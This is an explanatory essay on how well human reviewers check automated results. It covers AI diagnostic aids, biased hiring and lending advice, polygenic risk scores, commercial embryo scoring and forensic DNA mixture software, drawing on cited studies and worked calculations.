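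In a trial of 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some of them access to the language model GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access didn't significantly improve their diagnoses, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved physicians' work, but physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

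The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

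### An experiment with geneticists

Medical geneticists sometimes use software that suggests a syndrome from a photograph of the patient's face. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes an online experiment in which 31 geneticists judged 18 photographs of people with and without genetic syndromes, before and after seeing the software's answer. Some of the geneticists, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, such as a map of the facial regions that had influenced the result.

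Both groups became more accurate and more confident. The size of the gains depended on whether the software was right and how clear the facial features were. The explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but they prompted geneticists to look more critically at photographs the software had misjudged.

This experiment is closer to a genetics clinic than the others, but a geneticist can form an opinion of a face within seconds, whereas the evidence about a variant is spread across databases and papers. The studies of AI in variant interpretation mostly measured how well the software performed or how many diagnoses a team reached, not what share of the software's errors a reviewer would catch.

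### Does oversight prevent discrimination?

Lawmakers also rely on reviewers to protect people from biased systems. The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers provide this protection in a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that human oversight did not prevent discrimination.

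The researchers first recruited 528 "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train programs that predicted an applicant's performance. The "generic" programs could use gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" programs could use neither. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a generic program, advice from a fair one, or no advice. The researchers warned those advised by a generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

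Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic program as often as the fair one. They favoured women when working without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair program, and favoured men with the generic one. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair program did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that even when a program rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's output and still be influenced by its bias, which is another reason not to treat frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight.

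In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's point of view. They didn't say they were willing to challenge the organisation's guidelines, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI.

The professionals in the experiment earned money when their chosen applicants performed well, but not for being fair, so a bank that trained its staff on discrimination and checked their decisions might get better results. The findings apply only partly to genetics. They are most relevant to an insurer or employer who chooses between people. A clinical scientist who classifies a variant isn't choosing between patients, and is more likely to treat one group worse because of poor reference data than because of personal preference.

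### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

A reviewer needs to know how to do the work, and may lose that skill if software always does it. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

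Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises several objections to the design. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use AI or avoid it, and the patients in the two periods differed. It is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

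The result is harder to dismiss because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have an adenoma. That should have raised the detection rate slightly. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the study in a letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. They suggest regular practice with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating"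 and ask for rigorous trials.

Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against the software's benefits. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. The comparison with genetics is only suggestive. Specialists could never call variants across a genome by hand, so software can't have eroded that skill. But a trainee who has only ever approved automated classifications may not learn to recognise a bad one.

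### Green's case against relying on oversight

A law that requires human reviewers could do harm if they often fail. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can supervise algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence contradicts this. Relying on oversight then makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

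In genetics, the argument would apply to a hospital that learns its software performs poorly for patients of East African ancestry but keeps using it because a clinical scientist reviews every report. The scientist has only the same inadequate reference database to check against, and approves a report that wrongly names a harmless variant as the cause of a child's illness. An inquiry finds the scientist's signature on the report, but the people who chose the software knew about the problem and could have dealt with it.

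Green would not remove people from decisions, but he would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that the argument's first step is too sweeping. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives examples of oversight that worked, such as child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. In the 100,000 Genomes data, people also found diagnostic variants that the software's shortlist had missed, which is evidence against the idea that reviewers add nothing. Newer laws place duties on the maker and the organisation as well as the reviewer, so blame needn't fall on one employee.

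But the same article accepts that oversight fails in many applications and proposes requiring tests of whether it works, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen before that evidence exists. Green would make the agency wait, while a hospital might reply that waiting also harms patients with undiagnosed diseases.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

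Supporters of oversight argue that better design and training would prevent many of these failures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias does seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

The best direct evidence supports warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six fictional patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the patients contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

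The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians in effect received a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial can't show which helped. A laboratory could copy the method by running a second variant classifier and marking reports where the two disagree, but this would miss any error that both programs made.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people about possible errors made them less likely to pick up an AI's bias. The participants were 175 students who imagined they were clinicians and sorted coloured cells, so the result may not hold for specialists. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who had been warned about discrimination still followed the biased program.

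Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Explanations made the geneticists more critical of wrong answers about faces. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Citations helped the dermatology physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice harder to resist. A laboratory should therefore test explanations on cases where the software is wrong, because they may look very helpful when the software is right.

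The effect of training is harder to judge because everyone in both the Pakistan and traffic-light trials received it. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores, though they might have done even worse without it. Medical expertise may protect people better than training in AI. In a skin disease study that MIT IMES describes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while wrong output didn't mislead primary care providers. That conflicts with the mammography results, where even very experienced radiologists were often misled.

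Many experts also recommend that reviewers decide before they see the software's answer, but there is little direct evidence that this prevents errors. The dermatology physicians all decided first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Recording a first answer still lets a laboratory see when the software changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was for the better, which it can't learn from the final report alone.

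### What can a reviewer add when the software is better?

On some tasks, AI now outperforms the people who are supposed to check it. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real questions to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. AI access improved their plans, but the improved plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

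The physicians made little use of the AI. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. But they also thought of appropriate steps that it had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

Across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. A reviewer who checks only what the software wrote won't notice these, so reviewers may do more good by adding to its answer than by approving or rejecting it. A clinical scientist might likewise find more errors by checking what a filter has removed than by rereading the shortlist.

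Improving the software may also make people worse at checking it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI becomes more accurate, so they can get worse results with a better algorithm.

Software can do some of the checking instead. Wu and colleagues had language models review each other's answers and found that this could reduce potential harm, especially when the models came from different companies and a strong model gave the final answer. A laboratory could use a second program to check every report this way, including negative reports that no specialist has time to read. But a software check wouldn't count as human involvement under data protection law.

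People still have an advantage when they can get information the software lacks. For example, a clinical scientist can phone the referring physician, and a physician can examine the patient. People also have to make the decisions that depend on what the patient wants, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle those.

Human review is hardest to justify when a specialist reconsiders the same evidence as a more accurate program. If a laboratory has shown that its software classifies a certain kind of variant more accurately than its staff do, it could let staff change those results only when they can point to a new fact or an error in the data. This rule would prevent many wrong changes, though it would also let through some errors that a good specialist might have sensed but couldn't yet explain. The laboratory would therefore have to keep testing whether the software was still more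 accurate than its staff.

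## What can a reviewer check when the result is a polygenic score?

A polygenic score gives a reviewer much less to examine than the classification of a single variant, because hardly any of the thousands or even millions of variants in the score matters much alone. A clinical scientist who doubts a single-variant classification can look up the evidence and recalculate the points. Hospitals have begun to report polygenic scores despite this difficulty. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, started offering them for eight common diseases in late 2025, according to *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* (Haydarlou, Kramarenko and colleagues, 2026).

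### From variants to a risk

Researchers build a score from studies that compare the DNA of very large numbers of people with and without a disease. From these studies they estimate an effect size for each variant. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant, so the software multiplies the effect size by the number of copies and adds up the results:

score = Σ *βᵢxᵢ*

Here *βᵢ* is the effect size of variant *i*, and *xᵢ* is the number of copies the person carries. If someone has two copies of a variant with an effect size of 0.03 and one copy of a variant with an effect size of −0.02, those two variants add 0.04 to their score. *Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7.4 million variants in this sum for most of the traits it studies.

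The total means little until the laboratory compares it with the scores of a reference group. The laboratory usually reports how many standard deviations the person is above or below the group's average. About 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average.

To turn this position into a risk, the laboratory needs two more numbers, both from studies of other people. One is the risk at the average score. The other is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of disease rise with each standard deviation. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For a person *z* standard deviations above the average:

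odds = odds at the average score × (odds ratio)^*z*

risk = odds / (1 + odds)

### One score, two possible risks

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with an average score, and a woman's score is two standard deviations above average. The odds at the average score are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If the odds multiply by 1.6 with each standard deviation, hers are 0.11 × 1.6², or about 0.28, which is a risk of about 22%. If the score predicts the disease less well in her ancestry group and the odds multiply by only 1.2, hers are about 0.16 and her risk is about 14%.

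These odds ratios are realistic. Haydarlou and colleagues tested the standard score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, in a large US research programme. The odds ratio was 1.59 for people of European ancestry and 1.21 for people of African ancestry. Their new scores raised these figures to 1.89 and 1.39, which would change the two risks in the example to 28% and 18%.

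If a clinic offers heart monitoring to everyone with a risk above 20%, the woman qualifies at 22% but not at 14%. A reviewer cannot tell from her file which figure is right, because her DNA is the same in both cases and the laboratory has read it correctly. The right figure depends on how well the score predicts disease in people like her, and finding that out requires a study of such people.

Waiting doesn't show which risk is correct either, because both are compatible with her falling ill at 70 and with her living a long life without the disease. She may also die of something else first.

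### What the laboratory can still check

Once a laboratory has fixed the effect sizes, a score can go wrong technically only if the software misreads or misses some of the person's variants. Lin and colleagues measured how often such errors matter, using data from six people. Laboratories had read each person's DNA many times over the years, in one case 106 times. Repeated readings with the same technology and software gave very similar scores.

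Missing variants usually made little difference across the 115 traits in the study, but a missing variant with a large effect on a trait could matter. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that laboratories report a quality score with each result, giving the share of the polygenic score's predictive information that the person's data captured. A specialist could refuse to release a result with a low quality score. Even when the quality score is high, the polygenic score may predict the disease poorly, because the quality score measures only how complete the calculation is.

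The specialist can also check that the sample belongs to the right patient and that the laboratory used a suitable reference group. Average scores differ between ancestry groups, even when the risk of disease is the same. If the average in the woman's group is one standard deviation above the reference average, she is only one standard deviation above her group's average. With an odds ratio of 1.6, her risk would be about 15% instead of 22%.

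Current polygenic scores generally leave out rare variants, so a woman with a low score for breast cancer may still carry a pathogenic variant in *BRCA1*. If her family history is worrying, a physician or counsellor can arrange a test of that gene before she relies on the low score.

None of these checks confirms the risk itself. In its definition, Australia's pathology standards council places polygenic scores among tests whose results the end user cannot independently derive or verify.

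### Could an explanation make individual review possible?

An ordinary polygenic score is easy to explain because it is a sum of contributions from individual variants. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called XPRS that breaks a score down by variant and gene. A reviewer might learn that variants near a gene active in the heart account for part of a high score for atrial fibrillation. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the effect sizes are right for this patient.

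A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 1,000 variants that contribute most to the score would need 83 hours per patient. They would then have confirmed that the software read those variants correctly and that the genes seem relevant, but not that the patient's risk is 22%.

Deep-learning programs are harder to explain. Some predict the effect of a single variant, such as whether it damages a protein or changes how active a gene is. Developers can examine such a prediction by changing the DNA letters one at a time and recording how the output changes, or by highlighting the stretch of DNA that most influenced the output. Both methods describe how the program behaves, which may differ from what happens in a cell.

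An explanation can still help when it leads to a test. SpliceAI, a widely used program, predicts whether and where a variant makes cells join pieces of RNA incorrectly. A laboratory can then examine the patient's RNA to see whether this happens. A reviewer can check the prediction for an individual patient because the variant has one large effect that an experiment can detect. A polygenic score combines effects so small that the same experiment on one patient would usually detect none of them.

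Some researchers also use neural networks to calculate the whole score. The effect of one variant can then depend on others, so the contributions may not simply add up, and a list of them is only an approximation. Explanations are probably more useful to developers than to reviewers, because developers can look across thousands of people for signs that a network is relying on ancestry instead of biology. For an individual result, explanations don't give the reviewer an independent way to confirm the risk.

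### Accuracy across ancestry groups

Most of the studies behind these scores have used people of European ancestry. A variant in a score often just lies close to one that causes the disease, and people tend to inherit the two together. People in another population may inherit the two together less often, so the variant in the score predicts the disease less accurately.

Oselu and colleagues cite two studies, one of 17 traits and one of 245, in which polygenic scores developed in Europeans lost about 80% of their predictive performance in people of African ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, an analysis of 52 traits, found that predictive power averaged 24% of the European level in people of African ancestry, 37% in people of East Asian ancestry and 51% in people of South Asian ancestry. Scores for behavioural and social traits lost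 more predictive power than scores for traits closer to basic biology.

More diverse data helps, but it hasn't closed the gap in accuracy between populations. *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (Smit et al., 2025) used data from up to 5.1 million people of several ancestries. The resulting score explained 17.6% of the variation in body mass index among Europeans in the UK and 16% among East Asian Americans, but only 2.2% among rural Ugandans. Diet and living conditions may account for some of that difference.

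Scores built for a particular group can also be weak. *Improved polygenic risk prediction models for breast cancer* describes models for women of African ancestry, based on more than 36,000 women with and without the disease. Given one woman with breast cancer and one without, the main model gives the higher score to the woman with cancer about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even when a polygenic score performs well in an ancestry group, a reviewer can infer little about its accuracy for one member of that group. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, calculated scores for 69,500 people in UK Biobank and measured how far each prediction was from the person's actual trait. For height, a person's genetic distance from the people used to build the score explained only 0.51% of the variation in these errors. For most of the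 15 traits, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did, but still very little.

A laboratory shouldn't assume that a score will work for a patient just because the patient's ancestry matches that of the original study's participants. It should also test the score in people with different incomes and living conditions. "African ancestry" is a broad category, and Oselu and colleagues note that performance can differ sharply even between neighbouring African populations.

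### Equally good scores that disagree

Two scores can predict a disease equally well across a population and still rank the same person differently. Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024) reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers compared 48 scores for coronary artery disease in more than 260,000 people. Forty-six of the scores performed similarly overall, but 20% of the participants were in the highest-risk 5% by at least one score and in the lowest-risk 5% by another.

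That figure exaggerates the problem for a typical patient, who receives only one score, because comparing as many as 46 makes it more likely that two will disagree completely. *Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment*, a 2026 preprint, is a better guide. It compared 16 equally good heart disease scores in 4,137 people. A typical person's position varied by about 18 percentile points in either direction, so someone at the 70th percentile on one score might be at the 52nd or 88th on another.

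The researchers then added each score to a standard clinical risk model. They found that 54.6% of participants could be classified as low risk with one score and high risk with another. The changes were concentrated near the treatment thresholds in guidelines, and were far larger than those caused by errors in measuring blood pressure.

Nearly all the predictive power came from the genetic information the scores shared, and the scores disagreed roughly as much as chance would produce. This suggests that much of the difference between good scores is noise, and that combining several might give steadier results. *Instability of high polygenic risk classification and mitigation by integrative scoring* found that the people placed in the top 10% also varied widely between scores for three other traits, and it proposes combining scores.

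As with variant classifiers, a laboratory could run more than one well-validated score and warn the physician when the scores fall on different sides of a treatment threshold. This is one of the few useful checks for an individual, though agreement between scores would be less informative because many of them come from the same studies.

### Checking groups instead of individuals

Nobody can confirm one person's risk, so the evidence for a polygenic score has to come from groups of people. People who never see the patient's report do most of the checking.

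| Safeguard | Who must provide it | What it shows or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Validation by ancestry | The developer, using people who played no part in building the score | How well the score predicts disease in each group |
| Calibration | The developer, then the laboratory or health service using local data | Whether about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill |
| Agreed thresholds | Professional bodies and health services | Which level of risk justifies a scan or a drug |
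| Monitoring of outcomes | Health services and the developer, with oversight by regulators | Whether predictions stay accurate as patients and treatments change |
| Refusal to report | The laboratory director | A misleading figure for someone from a group without validation |

Checking calibration could show whether 22% or 14% is more accurate, but it takes many people. Among 100 people with the woman's score, researchers would expect either 22 or 14 to fall ill, and chance could easily hide the difference. Among 1,000, they would expect 220 or 140, a much clearer difference. Finding 1,000 people who score at least that high takes about 44,000 members of her ancestry group, although researchers can also learn from people with lower scores. Haydarlou and colleagues had 44,692 people of African ancestry in their main validation group.

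An agreed threshold makes reports consistent, but it can still be a poor threshold. eMERGE, a US research network, labels participants "high" or "average" risk for six diseases. For type 2 diabetes, it labels 2% of people "high" risk, and *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* estimates that this misses 94% of those who develop the disease. eMERGE doesn't give participants their absolute risk for these six diseases, so someone labelled "average" can't see how likely they are to become ill. A physician who knows the figures can at least explain that people labelled "average" may still develop the disease.

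Monitoring is difficult because successful prevention changes the outcome. If people with high scores take a drug and stay healthy, the original predictions will look too high, so the health service has to record who received treatment as well as who fell ill.

Refusing to report a score also disadvantages patients, often those from groups that genetic research has already neglected. Where a weaker but validated figure exists, reporting it honestly seems better than refusing. In the example, a laboratory could use the odds ratio of 1.39 for a woman of African ancestry, report 18%, and clearly explain the uncertainty. Without a validation study, the laboratory would have no sound basis for a number.

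The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached similar conclusions about the NHS after a two-year project. *Predicting* (Farmer, 2024) presents their findings on "AI-powered genomic health prediction", meaning polygenic scoring that uses AI to find patterns in genetic and health data. It describes these predictions as reasonably accurate for populations but relatively inaccurate for individuals, and often worse than conventional tests. Experts disagree about whether larger datasets and better AI will solve this.

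Farmer recommends against a wide rollout while these doubts remain, and would allow only targeted uses under strict conditions. The UK's medicines regulator would set minimum standards of accuracy for different demographic groups, and the NHS would need enough genetic counsellors for everyone who received a prediction. Farmer also calls for stronger protection against surveillance and discrimination, including by insurers.

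Some of its concerns would remain even if the predictions were accurate. The NHS could come to depend on companies whose systems it can't easily audit, or cut ordinary care because it expects prevention to reduce demand. A clinical scientist reviewing one report couldn't prevent either. The newer atrial fibrillation scores resolve some of the scientific doubts, but they are still much weaker for people of African ancestry, so a minimum standard for each ancestry group still makes sense.

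### Choosing between embryos

Embryo selection is the hardest case because there is no patient to examine, and the outcome may be 50 years away. Companies take a few cells from each embryo created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), read the DNA and give the parents predictions to compare.

Nucleus Genomics, a US company, offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. These results need different kinds of review because a laboratory specialist can examine a variant that causes a hereditary disease but can't confirm a prediction of one embryo's intelligence.

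#### How much could parents gain?

In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a model that could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Comparing the highest-scoring embryo with an average one is fairer and halves the figure, since parents without a score wouldn't normally pick the worst embryo.

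| Expected difference in IQ points | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest score (Nucleus) | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Highest score against average (Nucleus) | about 5 | about 7 |
| Gain estimated by a 2019 study in *Cell* | about 2.5 | about 3 |

Scores have improved since 2019, so a larger gain is plausible. Nucleus also tested its model on about 40,000 siblings, which is a good design because siblings share much of their upbringing. But the siblings were adults of European ancestry in the UK, and their "IQ" was measured with a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The result may not hold for children of other ancestries who grow up decades later.

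The score accounted for about 19% of the variation between siblings. If the predicted and unpredicted variation both follow a bell curve, the embryo ranked last of five would have about a one in five chance of becoming a more intelligent adult than the embryo ranked first. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal.

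For diseases, how a company presents the gain can matter more than its size. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) gives the example of type 1 diabetes. Embryo selection might reduce a child's relative risk by 35%, but only about 0.34% of the US population has the disease, so the absolute reduction would be 0.12 percentage points. About 830 couples would have to choose an embryo this way to prevent one case.

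Any gain also depends on having several embryos to choose from, and many IVF cycles produce only a few. The embryo with the best score may fail to implant, leaving the parents with one they have learned to think of as second best.

#### The professional societies and the defenders

ASRM concludes that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo scoring to patients, and that researchers should study it only under ethics board supervision. It points out that nobody can properly assess how well the scores predict adult disease until the children are adults. Its European counterpart, ESHRE, accepts that polygenic scores can identify groups at risk but considers individual predictions highly unreliable.

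Defenders of embryo scoring can reply that a couple with several healthy embryos has to choose one anyway, and that a weak prediction is better than picking at random. This argument is reasonable if the score has predicted differences between siblings of the couple's ancestry and the couple would have had the same IVF treatment without it. It is much weaker if they go through another cycle, with its costs and medical risks, to get an embryo with a better score.

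Another argument is that parents should be free to decide. ASRM agrees that their choices deserve respect but doesn't think this justifies selling an unproven test. People can also accept embryo selection in principle without trusting the present scores. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who has long argued that parents have a moral reason to select the child expected to have the best life, co-authored a 2022 paper that called polygenic embryo scoring "not ready for prime time".

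According to the Bulgarian news report *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“* (Vesti.bg, 2026), Jonathan Anomaly, a co-founder of the embryo-testing company Herasight, argues that critics of its NeuroRisk test are attacking the wrong method, because the test looks for rare damaging mutations instead of adding up thousands of small genetic differences. The test covers autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability, and costs $25,000 per batch of embryos.

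If so, a specialist could review more of the result, because a rare mutation in a known gene can be inspected. But the test still combines the mutations into a score from 0 to 100, relative to the general population. One of Herasight's scientists had two viable embryos, which scored 88 and about 60, and chose the one with the lower score. A specialist might confirm every mutation in both embryos but still be unable to confirm how much the difference in scores changes a child's chance of autism. The test also can't distinguish mild from severe forms.

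#### What a counsellor can add

A counsellor can't tell parents whether the ranking is right, but can ask the company for absolute risks and for evidence from siblings with the same ancestry as the couple. Family history also affects how much selection lowers the absolute risk. If a couple's children had a 5% risk of type 1 diabetes instead of 0.34%, and the same 35% relative reduction applied, selection would lower the risk by 1.75 percentage points. About 57 such couples would have to select embryos this way to prevent one case, which might change how the parents see the test.

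Before the results arrive, the counsellor can also discuss what the couple would do if only the lowest-ranked embryo were left. A couple who would transfer it anyway may decide they don't want the scores. If they already have the scores, and the company can't translate 88 and 60 into absolute risks, the counsellor can explain that nobody has shown them how large the difference in risk is.

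## Who reviews a computer's DNA or face match in a criminal investigation?

A forensic DNA comparison can also produce a number that no reviewer can recalculate by hand, and a jury may convict someone partly because of that number. Face recognition raises a similar problem earlier in an investigation, when a detective may have little more than a photograph and a computer's suggested match. In both cases, a person usually reviews the match before anyone acts on it. Whether this review protects an innocent suspect depends on what the reviewer compares the match with.

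### What the software weighs

Forensic laboratories usually measure about 20 places in the genome where a short stretch of DNA repeats, and rarely sequence the whole genome. They use these places because the number of repeats varies widely between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each place. A machine shows each allele as a peak on a chart, and a taller peak generally means more DNA.

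A clean sample from one person has at most two peaks at each tested place on the DNA, so an analyst can compare it with a suspect's profile by eye. A swab from a gun, however, may contain DNA from three people. Their alleles overlap, faint ones may not show up, and copying the DNA adds false peaks. Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well different combinations of people would explain the peaks. More than 100 state and federal laboratories in the United States have adopted such software, according to *When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026). The most used programs are STRmix and TrueAllele.

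The software reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose the DNA results would occur 2 times in 1,000 if the suspect contributed to the sample, and 2 times in a million if a stranger did instead. The likelihood ratio is 0.002 / 0.000002, or 1,000. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports excluding them.

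A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds that the DNA is the suspect's by 1,000, which doesn't necessarily make them 1,000 to 1. If 10,000 people, including the suspect, could equally well have left the DNA, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the test and about 1 to 10 after it, a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already reduced the number of possible sources to ten, the same ratio would give a probability of about 99%. The software calculates the ratio without that other evidence, so the court has to take it into account.

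The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there. Someone can shake a stranger's hand and then leave the stranger's DNA on a door handle.

### What the analyst chooses

Before running the program, the analyst estimates how many people contributed to the sample, removes peaks that look like errors, and chooses the two explanations that the program will compare. The laboratory sets a threshold below which it ignores peaks, and it chooses the population database that shows how common each allele is.

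These choices can greatly change the likelihood ratio. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with data from just two places in the DNA. The ratio was 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim had contributed to the sample, but only 8 when the alternative suspect was an untested brother. Both figures are reasonable answers to different questions, and the review concludes that a sample has no single true likelihood ratio.

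The software then does a calculation too large to do by hand. Four alleles at one place can be divided between two people in six ways, so 21 such places allow 6²¹ combinations, or about 22 quadrillion. The program must also estimate how much DNA each person left and how badly it has decayed. STRmix samples the possibilities randomly, concentrating on those that fit the peaks well, so two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

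The difference is sometimes large. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, analysed mixtures from Portuguese police cases. For one mixture, changing how STRmix modelled stray peaks took the ratio from 3.8 billion to about 0.00000002, or from overwhelming support for including the person to overwhelming support for excluding them. The results also varied greatly when the researchers repeated runs with the same settings, so the random search had probably stopped too soon. A longer run can solve this, but a reviewer who sees only one final ratio may not realise one was needed.

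The same team tested the effect of changing the assumed number of contributors in *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems* (2025). Assuming one more contributor changed STRmix's ratio more than 10,000-fold in 4% of the mixtures that experts had judged to come from two people, and in 13% of those from three. Short runs may again explain some of these changes. The ratio from EuroForMix, an open-source program, was much more stable, changing less than tenfold in 97% of cases.

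### One plastic bag, two programs

In a US federal drug case, two programs analysed a small amount of DNA from a plastic bag that had contained drugs. Both calculated that the results were more likely if the accused had not contributed DNA, but STRmix calculated 24 times more likely and TrueAllele between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times, depending on the reference population. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, attributes the difference to the programs' models, methods and thresholds. Thompson had advised the prosecution, which, unusually, was trying to keep the DNA evidence out of court. The case ended without a trial or a ruling on the evidence.

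STRmix's developers answered in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). The laboratory had told STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units of brightness, while TrueAllele used peaks down to about 10. The developers reran their program with other settings as an experiment:

| Program and settings | How many times more likely the results are if the accused did not contribute |
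|---|---|
| STRmix, threshold 40, two contributors (original) | 24 |
| STRmix, threshold 25, two contributors | 125,000 |
| STRmix, threshold 25, three contributors | 20 |
| STRmix, threshold 10, three contributors | 4 |
| TrueAllele (original) | 1.2 million to 16.7 million |

Every version favours the accused. But on a verbal scale that US laboratories use, 4 and 24 would count as "limited support" and anything over a million as "very strong support". A jury would probably understand those two phrases quite differently.

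According to the developers, Thompson recommends that analysts repeat such analyses with different thresholds and report any large differences. The developers strongly disagree, because nobody knows the truth in a real case, so a spread of ratios can't show which one is best, and an analyst who runs the program repeatedly may be tempted to pick a convenient answer. They compare the two programs to weather forecasters whose disagreement is of little use until someone checks how often each has been right. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics (2023), considers both programs right and says that STRmix used only about 10% of the data.

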